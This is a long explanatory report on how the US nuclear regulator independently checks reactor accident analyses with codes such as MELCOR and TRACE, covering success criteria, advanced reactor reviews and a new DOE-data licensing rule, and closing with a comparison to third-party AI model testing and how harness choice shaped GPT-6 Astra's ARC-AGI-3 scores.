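The runs needed a measurable definition of core damage, and no standard one existed. The staff compared several options, such as the water level in the vessel, and chose a cladding temperature of 2,200 °F, the same figure as the limit in 50.46. In their simulations of power failures and pipe breaks, the cladding always reached this temperature before it reached about 2,900 °F, where its reaction with steam speeds up sharply.

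Another test was whether the definition was too pessimistic. In a simulated power failure at Surry, the steam-driven feedwater pump did not start and 500 gallons a minute leaked from the seals of each main coolant pump. The cladding reached 2,200 °F after 2.1 hours. Restoring high-pressure injection then was too late to prevent melting, but restoring it half an hour earlier was enough. At Peach Bottom, injection restored at 2,200 °F quickly stopped the heating. The definition therefore leaves little spare time in at least one accident, and the last moment at which operators can save the core is not always when the cladding reaches 2,200 °F.

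Relief valves needed an assumption of their own, because a valve that opens and closes many times may eventually stick open. If it sticks with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it has stuck after $n$ openings is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The staff modeled the valve as sticking open once its cumulative chance of doing so reached 50%. For the relief valves on Surry's reactor cooling system, the plant's own risk assessment from around 2006 put the chance of sticking at 0.0028 per opening, so the valve would stick after 247 openings. An older assessment of the same plant put the chance at 0.0123, which gives 56 openings. A valve that sticks open can help as well as harm, because it lowers the pressure and lets low-pressure pumps inject water.

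### A criterion that held up

When a steam generator tube breaks, reactor water leaks into the steam side of the plant. The Surry risk model assumed that one high-pressure pump could replace the lost water. NRC analysts ran five cases with one or five broken tubes. Three pumps started automatically, and the operators switched off one or two of them after 15 minutes. None of the cases reached core damage within 24 hours, and the fuel was stable below 550 °F at the end.

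The analysts concluded that one pump was enough, but only one run had just a single pump available. In that run, only one tube had broken and the relief valve on the damaged steam generator could not stick open. The result is good evidence that one pump is enough when a single tube breaks, but weaker evidence for worse cases.

### Criteria that were too strict

For feed and bleed, the Surry model required one high-pressure pump and two relief valves. The analysts simulated it with one valve, at Surry's power of 2,546 MW and at 2,900 MW, the highest among similar plants. They assumed that the operators did not start the pump early, so it started only when rising containment pressure triggered it, 1.3 to 2 hours into the accident.

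One valve was enough to prevent early core damage. In two of the three runs, the top of the core was briefly uncovered after about 1.6 hours, but the water returned before the fuel heated up significantly. All three runs ended in core damage after 11.7 to 13.5 hours, but only because the analysts left out recirculation, in which the pumps reuse water collected at the bottom of the containment when the storage tank is nearly empty.

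A hand calculation makes the result plausible. According to the NRC report, this group of plants has pumps that deliver 150 gallons a minute (about 9.5 kg a second) at close to full reactor pressure. Heating and boiling off that much cold water takes about 23 MW. The Way-Wigner formula gives about the same decay heat for Surry an hour and a half after shutdown, and less from then on. For a reactor that had been running at 2,900 MW, decay heat would fall to that level after about two and a half hours.

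In six SPAR models, the staff changed the requirement from two valves to one. The models now match the companies' own risk models for these plants, so in this case the industry's less demanding assumption was the better one. The correction was important because the sequence accounted for 9.3% of the core damage frequency from internal events in the Surry model.

The criterion for large pipe breaks was also too strict. It required a low-pressure pump and the pressurised emergency water tanks in both undamaged cooling loops. The MELCOR runs supported replacing the two tanks with either one tank or one high-pressure pump, and the staff made this change in the same six models. MELCOR is less suited to such fast accidents, but the hottest successful run with a break of 6 inches or more peaked at 1,494 °F, about 700 °F below the damage threshold. The change can have had little effect on the total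 risk, because large breaks contributed only 0.06% of it.

### Criteria that were too lenient

The clearest example comes from Byron's risk model, which assumed that feed and bleed would work with either a safety injection pump or a charging pump, as long as two relief valves opened. Corson and colleagues tested this assumption in an accident that begins with the loss of a DC electrical supply and leaves the plant without feedwater. They found that one valve was enough with a charging pump, but proposed no longer counting a safety injection pump as sufficient, even with both valves open.

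| Accident at Byron | Old criterion | Proposed criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Feed and bleed without a pipe break | Either kind of pump and two valves | A charging pump and one valve |
| Feed and bleed after a small pipe break | Either kind of pump and two valves | A charging pump and one valve, or a safety injection pump and two valves |

A charging pump can inject at full reactor pressure, while a safety injection pump cannot inject until the pressure falls, which a small break helps to bring about. The old criterion was therefore too strict for charging pumps and, in accidents without a break, too lenient for safety injection pumps. Adding a safety margin to it would not have corrected both errors.

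After Fukushima, the NRC required plants to keep portable pumps and generators for long power failures. In the Duane Arnold runs, this equipment prevented core damage in every simulated power failure that included it. Without it, long-term cooling worked only if operators vented the containment early and the plant's condensate storage tank was available to supply water. The SPAR models did not include the tank's availability as a condition, so they could count a plant as safe when it had no suitable source of water.

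Surry's criterion for medium pipe breaks also seems too lenient in one respect. It required a high-pressure pump and either the emergency tanks or auxiliary feedwater, which supplies the steam generators when the main feedwater fails. Taken literally, it would count a 6-inch break with one high-pressure pump and auxiliary feedwater as a success, even without the tanks or a low-pressure pump. In a run of that case, the cladding reached 2,200 °F after about 17 minutes.

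The NRC staff kept the criterion but noted that the runs supported refining it. The error may matter little, because Surry's high-pressure pumps need the low-pressure pumps during recirculation. Without them, the plant would run out of cooling later anyway, and the risk model would probably count core damage for that reason.

The same runs show why the staff had to test several break sizes. With one emergency tank and one low-pressure pump, the core survived a 6-inch break but not a 4-inch one. Pressure falls more slowly with the smaller break, so the pump began to inject after 27 minutes instead of 11. The cladding had passed 2,200 °F after 16 minutes.

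### What changed in the models

The 2011 study also led to changes in the models of many boiling water reactors. In these reactors, pumps send a small flow of water to the control rod drives, and that water ends up in the vessel. The staff began counting two of these pumps as adequate cooling after the main high-pressure systems had worked for a time, and one pump as adequate late in an accident. For Duane Arnold, Campbell and colleagues again found that one pump, running at the higher flow that follows a shutdown, could maintain the water level. Both they and Corson's team described their other findings as potential changes, so the reports do not show that the NRC adopted them.

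The staff did not make every change that the MELCOR runs supported. The Surry model assumes core damage if AC power has not returned when the batteries run out, after about four hours. In a MELCOR run with normal seal leakage, the plant lost its steam-driven feedwater pump at four hours but did not reach core damage until nearly 11 hours. The staff kept the assumption because the plant needs battery power to operate the circuit breakers that reconnect it to the grid. MELCOR cannot calculate whether operators could restore power after the batteries run out.

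The NRC published a draft of the 2011 report for comment, which let the industry check the regulator's work. Exelon, the owner of Byron and co-owner of Peach Bottom, pointed out that the simulations left out a step in the plants' procedures, in which operators switch off the main coolant pumps. When the staff reran three cases, core damage in the feed-and-bleed case came after 11.5 hours instead of 11.8, and the other two changed even less. After publication, the NRC also corrected an error in its Peach Bottom model, which shut off one injection system at a water level 10 inches below the real setting. The staff did not expect the error to affect whether the core stayed cool.

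### MELCOR and the industry's codes

For the power failures at Surry, the analysts compared MELCOR's results with calculations by Westinghouse, the reactor's designer. For cases in which the steam-driven feedwater pump works, the table gives the time until the top of the core is uncovered.

| Leak from each main coolant pump | MELCOR | Westinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| 21 gallons a minute | 13 hours | 13 hours |
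| 182 gallons a minute | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| About 500 gallons a minute | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |

The NRC report calls this good agreement, which is fair for a risk model that sorts accidents into broad groups. But a difference of half an hour matters if operators have only two hours to restore power. Neither calculation is consistently more pessimistic than the other.

American companies mostly use a different code, the Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP), to work out success criteria. It belongs to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research organisation. NRC's *Compendium of Analyses to Investigate Select Level 1 Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) compares MELCOR with an EPRI study that used MAAP4, for a loss of all feedwater. The NRC's contractor, Energy Research, Inc., varied the reactor's power, the size of the relief valve, the pump's flow and the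 time at which operators start feeding, among other inputs. This produced a range of peak temperatures instead of one. The temperature at which damage begins is uncertain too, so the chance of core damage is

$$P=\int \Pr(T_{\max}>T)\,g(T)\,dT$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the highest calculated temperature and $g(T)$ describes how likely damage is to begin at each temperature $T$.

The NRC reports good agreement between the two codes, but two codes that handle the basic heat balance correctly should agree on feed and bleed if they receive similar inputs. The result depends mainly on decay heat, pump flow and valve size, and the analyst supplies all three.

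The codes disagree much more once fuel melts. EPRI and the US Department of Energy compared MELCOR with the newer MAAP5 for the accident in Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. The results differed significantly in the pressure inside the vessel when its bottom failed, the amount and temperature of the molten material that reached the containment, and how fast it got there.

The most likely cause is that the codes treat collapsed fuel in the core differently. In MELCOR, steam can still flow through the debris and carry heat away. In MAAP, a crust tends to seal the debris, so a larger and hotter pool forms and can pour out quickly. Neither assumption is obviously wrong. The difference has little effect on success criteria, because those calculations only need to follow an accident until the cladding reaches 2,200 °F, well before the fuel collapses.

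As with TRACE, the user's choices also affect the results. Leonard and Ashbaugh warn in *A Direct Comparison of MELCOR 1.8.3 and MAAP4 Results* that user input to either code can cause major differences. Two similar plants could therefore get different success criteria even if both companies had used MAAP.

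## New reactor types: shared codes and reviews done by other agencies

The NRC built TRACE and MELCOR for water-cooled reactors. Companies now also want to build reactors cooled by liquid sodium, helium or molten salt. The agency has fewer suitable formulas and far fewer measurements for these designs. It has extended MELCOR and SCALE to some of them and borrowed other codes from the Department of Energy (DOE), which also funds some of the reactors. Executive Order 14300 calls for faster reviews, and a new rule lets applicants build on safety reviews by DOE or the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense.

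### What changes without water

Most of the tests behind TRACE concern the behavior of steam and water, such as how fast bubbles rise, when a fuel rod dries out, and how much escapes through a break. Little of this matters in Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to build at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Sodium boils at about 880 °C at atmospheric pressure, hundreds of degrees above its normal temperature in a reactor. The vessel has no openings below the surface of the sodium, so a broken pipe would not drain it. The limits in 50.46 apply only to reactors cooled by ordinary water, and the NRC exempted TerraPower from the usual analysis of emergency cooling.

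The staff have other things to check instead. One is how heat passes from the fuel to the coolant, which depends on the Prandtl number:

$$\mathrm{Pr} = \frac{c_p\,\mu}{k}$$

Here $c_p$ is the fluid's heat capacity, $\mu$ its viscosity and $k$ its ability to conduct heat. The number is about 1 for hot water but only about 0.005 for sodium at 500 °C, because liquid metal conducts heat so well. Engineers therefore use different formulas for the two. A standard one for water and gases flowing through a heated pipe, and one for liquid metals, are

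$$\mathrm{Nu} = 0.023\,\mathrm{Re}^{0.8}\,\mathrm{Pr}^{0.4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Nu} = 7 + 0.025\,(\mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{Pr})^{0.8}$$

The Reynolds number, $\mathrm{Re}$, indicates how turbulent the flow is, and the Nusselt number, $\mathrm{Nu}$, compares the heat transfer with conduction alone. For sodium at a Reynolds number of 50,000, the water formula gives a Nusselt number of 16 and the liquid-metal formula gives 9, so a code that used the water formula would overestimate heat transfer by about 75%.

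In a channel 4 mm wide, with a megawatt of heat entering through each square metre of wall, the right formula gives a wall temperature about 7 °C above the sodium's, and the wrong one gives about 4 °C. An error of 3 °C would rarely matter.

Natural circulation is harder to model. After a shutdown, Natrium can lose its heat without pumps, as hot sodium rises through a large pool, cools and sinks. Some of the heat crosses a gap between the reactor vessel and a second vessel around it, and air carries it away. TRACE already has trouble modeling large open pools of water.

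The core also responds to changes in its shape. As it heats up, the fuel and steel expand and more neutrons escape, which lowers the power. Expanding sodium can have the opposite effect. Suppose a calculation shows that heating the core by 100 °C removes 50 cents of reactivity through expansion of the core and adds 30 cents through the sodium, for a net effect of minus 20 cents. If the core's expansion really removes only 40 cents, a fifth less than calculated, the net effect is minus 10 cents, half the calculated safety effect. PARCS, which calculates reactor power for TRACE, mainly accounts for changes in water density and fuel temperature and doesn't calculate how fuel rods bend.

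The coolant in helium-cooled reactors can't boil either. If it escapes, the heat has to leave by conduction and radiation through graphite, and the main question is how much radioactive material gets through the coatings on the tiny fuel particles. In some molten salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in the salt, so there is no cladding temperature to calculate. The moving salt also carries some atoms out of the core before they release their delayed neutrons, which makes the power harder to control.

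### MELCOR, SCALE and the borrowed codes

For severe accidents, the NRC extended its existing codes, MELCOR and SCALE. According to World Nuclear News' *Sandia extends computer modelling code to advanced reactors*, Sandia began this work on MELCOR in 2018. To show that MELCOR was ready, the developers modelled three published designs: a microreactor from Los Alamos, a helium-cooled reactor and a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. They simulated a wide range of accidents in each and calculated how much radioactive material would escape.

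These simulations show that MELCOR can represent such plants, but not that its answers are right. Larry Humphries, the lead developer, considers the code ideal for new designs because analysts can vary uncertain inputs and learn which ones matter. This works for uncertainties the analysts know about, but varying inputs won't reveal that the code lacks an important process.

The NRC turned mainly to codes from DOE's national laboratories for the tasks that TRACE would normally do. SAM, from Argonne, calculates flow and heat in reactors with coolants such as sodium and salt. Griffin calculates how neutrons behave, and BISON covers the fuel. A software framework called MOOSE lets these codes exchange results with one another and with the NRC's own. The agency calls the whole collection the Comprehensive Reactor Analysis Bundle.

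Sharing DOE's codes could save the NRC years of development. The NRC took about 11 years to get TRACE from plan to validated version, even though TRACE merged existing codes for only one coolant. DOE's laboratories also have the longest American experience with other coolants. Argonne, for example, ran Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho for three decades, and the NRC staff consider EBR-II the reactor most closely related to Natrium.

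But companies can use DOE's codes too. Kairos Power, which is building a salt-cooled test reactor in Tennessee, bases its own system and fuel codes on SAM and BISON. If the NRC staff check a Kairos calculation with SAM, both calculations rely on much of the same code.

### What a shared code can still check

To see what a shared code hides, it helps to split the bias of each result into a part $c$ from the code and a part $m$ from the input model. With 1 for the company and 2 for the staff, the difference between the two results is

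$$y_1 - y_2 = (c_2 - c_1) + (m_2 - m_1)$$

If both sides use the same code, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are roughly equal and mostly cancel when the results are compared. They may not be exactly equal, because a code's error also depends on what it has to model. Suppose the code predicts a fuel temperature 80 °C too low, and a mistake in the company's input model lowers the prediction by another 30 °C. Staff using the same code with a perfect input model would see only the 30 °C difference, because their own result would also be 80 °C too low.

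The same cancellation is also a reason to share codes. When both analyses use the same code, any difference in their results must come from the inputs or the chosen options, so the staff can check those directly.

A review can therefore be partly independent. The staff can have their own code, input model, analysts and experimental data in any combination, and each exposes different mistakes.

| What is independent | What it can reveal | Example |
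|---|---|---|
| Code | A poor formula or a missing process | MELCOR and MAAP5 disagreed about how collapsed fuel behaves at Fukushima |
| Input model | A wrong dimension or an unjustified setting | Staff modelling Maine Yankee would probably not have chosen a loss coefficient of 600 |
| Analyst | A case or an assumption that the company didn't question | Lu used NuScale's own code and model to study operators refilling the reactor |
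| Experimental data | A fault that both codes share | The KATHY tests measured when fuel rods fail to re-wet |

In the cases from water-cooled reactors, other things often mattered more than having a separate code. The worst faults at Maine Yankee were in the choice of breaks and the settings, and ACRS members noticed NuScale's diluted water without running a code. An agency with limited money might therefore do better to borrow a code and spend the savings on good analysts and its own input models.

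Sharing a code is riskier for reactors cooled by sodium, helium or salt, because the physics in these codes has had much less testing and sharing hides faults in it. Data are also scarce. Anyone who writes a code for a sodium-cooled pool reactor will want to test it against EBR-II, so even two separately written codes may reflect the peculiarities of that one small reactor. The NRC could reduce the problem by withholding some measurements from the developers and testing the borrowed code on them, or by paying for new experiments.

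Another objection to borrowing from DOE is that it promotes nuclear power. Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974 because many people thought it could not do both honestly, and DOE inherited the promotional role. TerraPower created a subsidiary to bid for money from DOE's demonstration programme, and that subsidiary will own the Kemmerer plant. The needs of the companies DOE supports will partly determine which models it improves and which tests it pays for, though this does not make SAM's equations wrong.

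### Natrium: audits now, calculations later

TerraPower applied for a construction permit for Kemmerer in March 2024. The reactor would produce 840 MW of heat and 336 MW of electricity, or up to 500 MW for short periods by using heat stored in molten salt. According to RadWaste & Materials Monitor, the NRC first planned to finish the review by August 2026, then moved the date up to 31 December 2025. The staff finished in early December, and the Commission granted the permit in March 2026. It was the first permit in more than 50 years for a commercial power reactor not cooled by water.

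In the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), the agency's acting executive director, Michael King, attributes the speed to a core team of reviewers, extensive audits and shorter write-ups. The staff also reviewed 13 of TerraPower's reports on its methods alongside the application, and asked the agency's lawyers to look only at the parts with the greatest legal risk.

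The NRC's *Integrated Evaluations*, a draft chapter of the safety evaluation, describes how the staff relied on an audit to review the plant's overall risk. TerraPower had estimated how often accidents might happen and what radiation doses they would cause, then compared the totals with three targets. One is that the average risk of an early death within a mile of the site should stay below 5 in 10 million a year. The staff examined the files behind the estimates and confirmed that the company had used methods the NRC had already approved. The results were averages without any range of uncertainty, but the staff accepted them because they were far below the targets. The discussion of overall risk doesn't mention a staff calculation.

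An audit works well for confirming that a company followed its method, but it is a weaker test of the company's assumptions. TerraPower included some extremely unlikely accidents in which sodium boils, and assumed that the boiling would stay local instead of spreading through the pool. The company acknowledged that this might underestimate the risk. The staff accepted the assumption mainly because the method didn't require TerraPower to include such accidents at all. That is procedurally fair, but it doesn't show whether the assumption is right. An independent calculation could have shown how much the results depend on it.

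The staff did not go further because TerraPower was applying for a construction permit. Such a permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant requests that approval, and TerraPower didn't. *The Facility*, another draft chapter from the NRC, says that the application may describe the design at a "functional or conceptual level" and that the staff will evaluate it in depth when the company applies to operate the plant.

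The NRC staff do seem to have made at least one estimate of their own. TerraPower had not finished its risk assessment for earthquakes, so the staff looked at what would happen if several systems failed together and estimated the doses with nothing to reduce them. The company then changed how it classified equipment for earthquakes. King doesn't mention a code when describing this work, and a rough calculation may have been enough. The staff used their estimate much as they ordinarily use a confirmatory analysis, to decide where to press the company for changes.

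King wrote in his paper that the staff "performed the preliminary analysis and evaluation" of the plant's equipment. Anybody who read only his version might think that the NRC had done the accident analysis itself. In a nearly identical sentence in the draft chapter, the staff considered an analysis "which the applicant prepared". The draft is almost certainly right, because the regulations require the applicant to supply this analysis.

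In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) supported the permit but listed a good deal of unfinished work. TerraPower still has to validate its models of natural circulation and of heat transfer across the gap between the vessels. The application didn't discuss the uncertainties in some of the most complex calculations, including those of how the core's changing shape affects its power. The committee also suspected that the company might need a model of how power varies across the core, because a simpler model that treats the core as a single point could miss important effects.

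TerraPower's analysis assumed that only one control rod would withdraw by mistake and that the pumps would slow down gradually after losing power. The committee wanted more attention to worse cases, such as both pumps jamming at once. Natrium is supposed to prevent or survive these worse cases with devices such as an interlock on the control rods, but TerraPower had not yet decided whether the interlock should count as safety equipment.

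These are good candidates for confirmatory analysis. The risk of waiting is that TerraPower will have built much of the plant before anybody does the analysis. If a staff calculation then shows that the air passages are too small to remove the heat, the company will have to make an expensive change, and the NRC will be under pressure to find the existing design acceptable. But a detailed staff model of a design that is still changing could be out of date within a year.

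### The BWRX-300: a water-cooled reactor

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) wants to build a BWRX-300, a 300 MW boiling water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, at Clinch River in Tennessee. The staff have a suitable code for this reactor, TRACE, which they already used to check GE's earlier ESBWR.

The NRC's *Safety Analyses*, the chapter of the safety evaluation on accidents, states that the staff based its conclusions on TVA's application, the supplements on the docket and an audit. This doesn't rule out the staff having used TRACE. Under the 2016 job aid, a finding can't rest on the staff's own run, so the stated basis might be the same whether or not there was one. An outsider therefore can't tell from such a statement how independently the staff checked an accident analysis, which is a weakness of the rule.

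The audit found that several of the engineering calculations were labeled for another project, a BWRX-300 under construction at Darlington in Ontario. A rerun would probably not have revealed this. The staff had to establish whether the calculations also applied to Clinch River. In April 2026, TVA replied that both plants use the same standard design and that TVA had specified no deviations from that design. The staff accepted this.

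The staff also declined to endorse the vendor's "Safety Strategy", a new framework for sorting accidents and deciding which equipment must cope with them. They judged the resulting design against the existing regulations instead. They found some of the calculation methods good enough for a construction permit but not for an operating licence. The analyses for the licence must, for example, cover the full range of conditions in which TVA may run the reactor. As with Natrium, the staff reasoned that the remaining problems could wait if changes to operating limits or small modifications would solve them.

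A TRACE run would be only partly independent here, because TRACE shares its origins with TRACG, the vendor's accident code. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 TRACG Application* (2025) gives TRACG's history. Los Alamos wrote the original TRAC for pressurised water reactors. From 1979, General Electric and the Idaho laboratory developed a version for boiling water reactors together, and the NRC, the company and the industry's research institute, EPRI, shared the early costs. By the mid-1980s General Electric and the laboratory each had their own version, and the two were "very similar". TRACE inherited its boiling water components from the government's side of this work.

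The two codes have developed separately for 40 years since, and GE Hitachi can change TRACG further. Under the method in its report, the company may update the code's nuclear calculations without NRC approval if the key results shift by less than one standard deviation. It would compare results for a typical event of each kind and send them to the NRC for information. If the company compares each update only with the previous one, several small changes in the same direction could add up to a large shift. Occasional runs with an independent code would be a good way to detect this.

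### The 18-month limit

Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 calls for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations and for fixed deadlines, including a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor. Caps on the fees the agency can charge for its hours are supposed to enforce these deadlines. A year later, the NRC (2026) reported that it had proposed fixed caps on certain fees.

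The NRC already aims to decide on advanced reactors in "no more than 18 months", according to the agency's Jeremy Groom in News Letter Journal's *TerraPower passes final safety evaluation for permit*. The Natrium review, which formally fell outside the order, shows how tight that limit is. The staff took just over 18 months from accepting the application to finishing their safety evaluation. The permit took about 23 months from the day TerraPower applied, and the company still needs an operating licence.

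Once a review reaches its fee cap, the NRC has to pay for any extra hours from other funds. The applicant then has less reason to object to a confirmatory calculation by NRC staff, but NRC managers have more reason not to approve it.

### Reviews by DOE and the Department of War

The order also asks for a faster route for reactors that DOE or the Department of War has already tested, in which the NRC should look only at risks that arise from the new commercial use, not at those the other department has addressed. The NRC proposed a rule for this route in April 2026. Jeremy Bowen, who runs its Office of Advanced Reactors, said in an NRC press release that the agency would build on the earlier work rather than repeat it.

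The NRC finalized the rule on 22 October, according to Patel (2026), *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*. It is less clear when the rule took effect. It was due to do so 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, and ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the NRC expected publication within a week, which would mean late November. But when the agency issued guidance for the new route on 23 November, it described the rule as "being published separately", according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). If the rule was published the same day as the guidance, it would take effect around 23 December.

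The final text is milder than the order. An applicant could already show that a new design works through analysis, tests, a prototype or operating experience. In its NRC rule, the agency adds the option of citing information from a previous DOE or Department of War authorisation. The applicant must still:

- explain how each part of the earlier authorisation meets the NRC's own requirements;
- deal with any change in the design, the way it functions, the hazards, the site or the assumptions behind the safety case;
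- under Part 53, consider how the plant's systems affect one another and the full range of conditions in which they must work.

So the staff mainly have to verify that the two reactors match, which can be difficult. Suppose DOE has authorised a small gas-cooled reactor that loses its decay heat through the vessel wall, and the company wants to sell a version twice as large in every dimension, with the same power per cubic metre. The larger reactor produces eight times as much heat, but its wall has only four times the area, so each square metre has to carry twice as much heat and the fuel will run hotter in an accident. The demonstration would still be useful evidence, but only through a calculation that connects the small reactor to the large one, and the staff would have to decide whether to trust that calculation.

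### Duplicate work or an independent check

Supporters of the rule include the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. FedScoop reports that supporters described traditional licensing as slow and expensive. If one agency has spent months establishing that a shutdown system works, the applicant gains nothing by paying another agency to do it again, and the second agency's staff could use the time for questions nobody has examined.

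A stronger argument is that a working demonstration reactor can provide measurements of the actual design, which code comparisons can't. If the staff get temperatures and flows from a real shutdown, they can use them to test both the company's code and their own. For coolants with so little data, those measurements could be more useful than another simulation.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, opposed the rule, along with Oregon's energy department and New York's energy research authority. Opponents worried that it would bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because the departments' data may be classified. They also said that DOE and the military may accept different levels of risk and forms of containment from those required of a commercial plant. A reactor on a remote government site can reasonably have weaker barriers than one near a town. The NRC received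 about 140 comments and in response added a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same.

Both sides have a point, because "information from a prior authorisation" can mean either measurements, which the NRC staff can examine and use in their own calculations, or DOE's conclusion that a risk is acceptable. Accepting that conclusion would make the NRC's review much less independent, because DOE's analysts would probably have used DOE's codes and the company's description of the plant. Normal operation of the demonstration reactor wouldn't make up for this, since nobody will have tested it in the worst accidents.

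The rule allows the staff to ask for the measurements and run their own calculations, but the order discourages them from re-examining risks that DOE has addressed. How much they check will depend on their managers and on how many people they have. Many applications may arrive soon. In August 2026, the Army's Janus programme awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate microreactors at military bases, and their designs could later use the new route. A separate proposal, Part 57, would create a microreactor licensing system with a similar provision.

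The NRC is losing people faster than usual, and the White House's budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs, about 7% of the roughly 2,800 staff the agency had in 2025. These figures don't show how many of those people can run TRACE or MELCOR. Commissioner Crowell told Congress that interns and fellows would replace the senior people who had left. The newcomers will need years to learn when to doubt a result, and when the agency reviews a sodium-cooled reactor, it may have nobody left who has seen one before.

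## Test tools that AI overseers already run themselves

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish test results for their own models, much as reactor companies submit their own accident analyses. Outside organisations also test the models, using their own tasks and software. Their work is easier than the NRC's in one respect, because they can give the real model a task and record what it does. But the results also depend, sometimes to a surprising degree, on how they run and score the test.

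### The testers and their tools

Two of the main testers are government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was founded in 2023 and has studied more than 30 advanced systems. Unlike the NRC, it has no licensing role, and it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

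Its American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can learn little from its tests. It still issues guidance, such as the draft that it put out for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

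The other two testers, METR and the ARC Prize Foundation, have no public authority. METR is a nonprofit research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, and ARC Prize runs a series of puzzle tests.

| Tester | Tasks | Software | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, chemistry and biology questions, simulated attacks on whole networks | Inspect, a toolkit for running tests | Experts' scores on the science questions, and an estimate of how long people would need for an attack |
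| CAISSI | DualChem, 600 chemistry questions developed with the company Scale AI | A separate testing platform at NIST, its parent | Experts' ratings of how dangerous each question is |
| METR | 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Several harnesses, some of them from developers | Times of paid professionals |
| ARC Prize | Turn-based games without instructions | Two harnesses | About 500 members of the public |

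A harness is the software around an AI model in a test. It gives the model tasks, tools and memory, and records its answers.

Testers can share the software that runs their tests, but they have to keep many of the questions secret, because developers may train their models on anything public. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so his company held back DualChem's questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which NIST grades models on its own data. AISI lets anyone use Inspect, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its tests.

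An AI test can become inaccurate if the model has seen the answers. The NRC does not have this problem with TRACE, which stays just as accurate when companies use it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC Prize's current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games that the player has never seen. Nobody explains the controls, rules or goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 people, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that needs many more actions than this has learned less efficiently, even if it eventually wins.

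On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release its GPT-6 Astra model, the ARC Prize foundation published two sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sets come from the same "Semi-Private" games, which ARC Prize keeps separate from its public ones, but each set used a different harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. During a game, the model can carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features the developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

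| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

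The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ by 37 points. The harness also affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort without them. On the games it solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

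Some of the Standard results are strange. Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Anyone who tested only one of those settings could have misjudged what reasoning contributes.

Both harnesses are reasonable choices. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer intended. The second is usually more relevant for a safety test, because an overseer wants to know the most a model can do, and a harness that removes much of the model's memory will make it look less capable than it is. Two competent testers could still choose different harnesses, just as two competent teams can make different choices when they use TRACE.

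The scores are easy to misuse when they are reported without the name of the harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

ARC Prize ran a new test here rather than repeating an analysis by OpenAI or auditing the company's records. OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's other result showed how much of that score depended on OpenAI's memory features.

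The closest thing to a rerun came from the developer. In July, OpenAI had repeated ARC Prize's test on GPT-5.6 Sol with its own harness, because Sol's official score seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings turned on, Sol solved all six levels. The settings preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations, as the Provider Adapter does. Five weeks later ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of score, perhaps partly in response.

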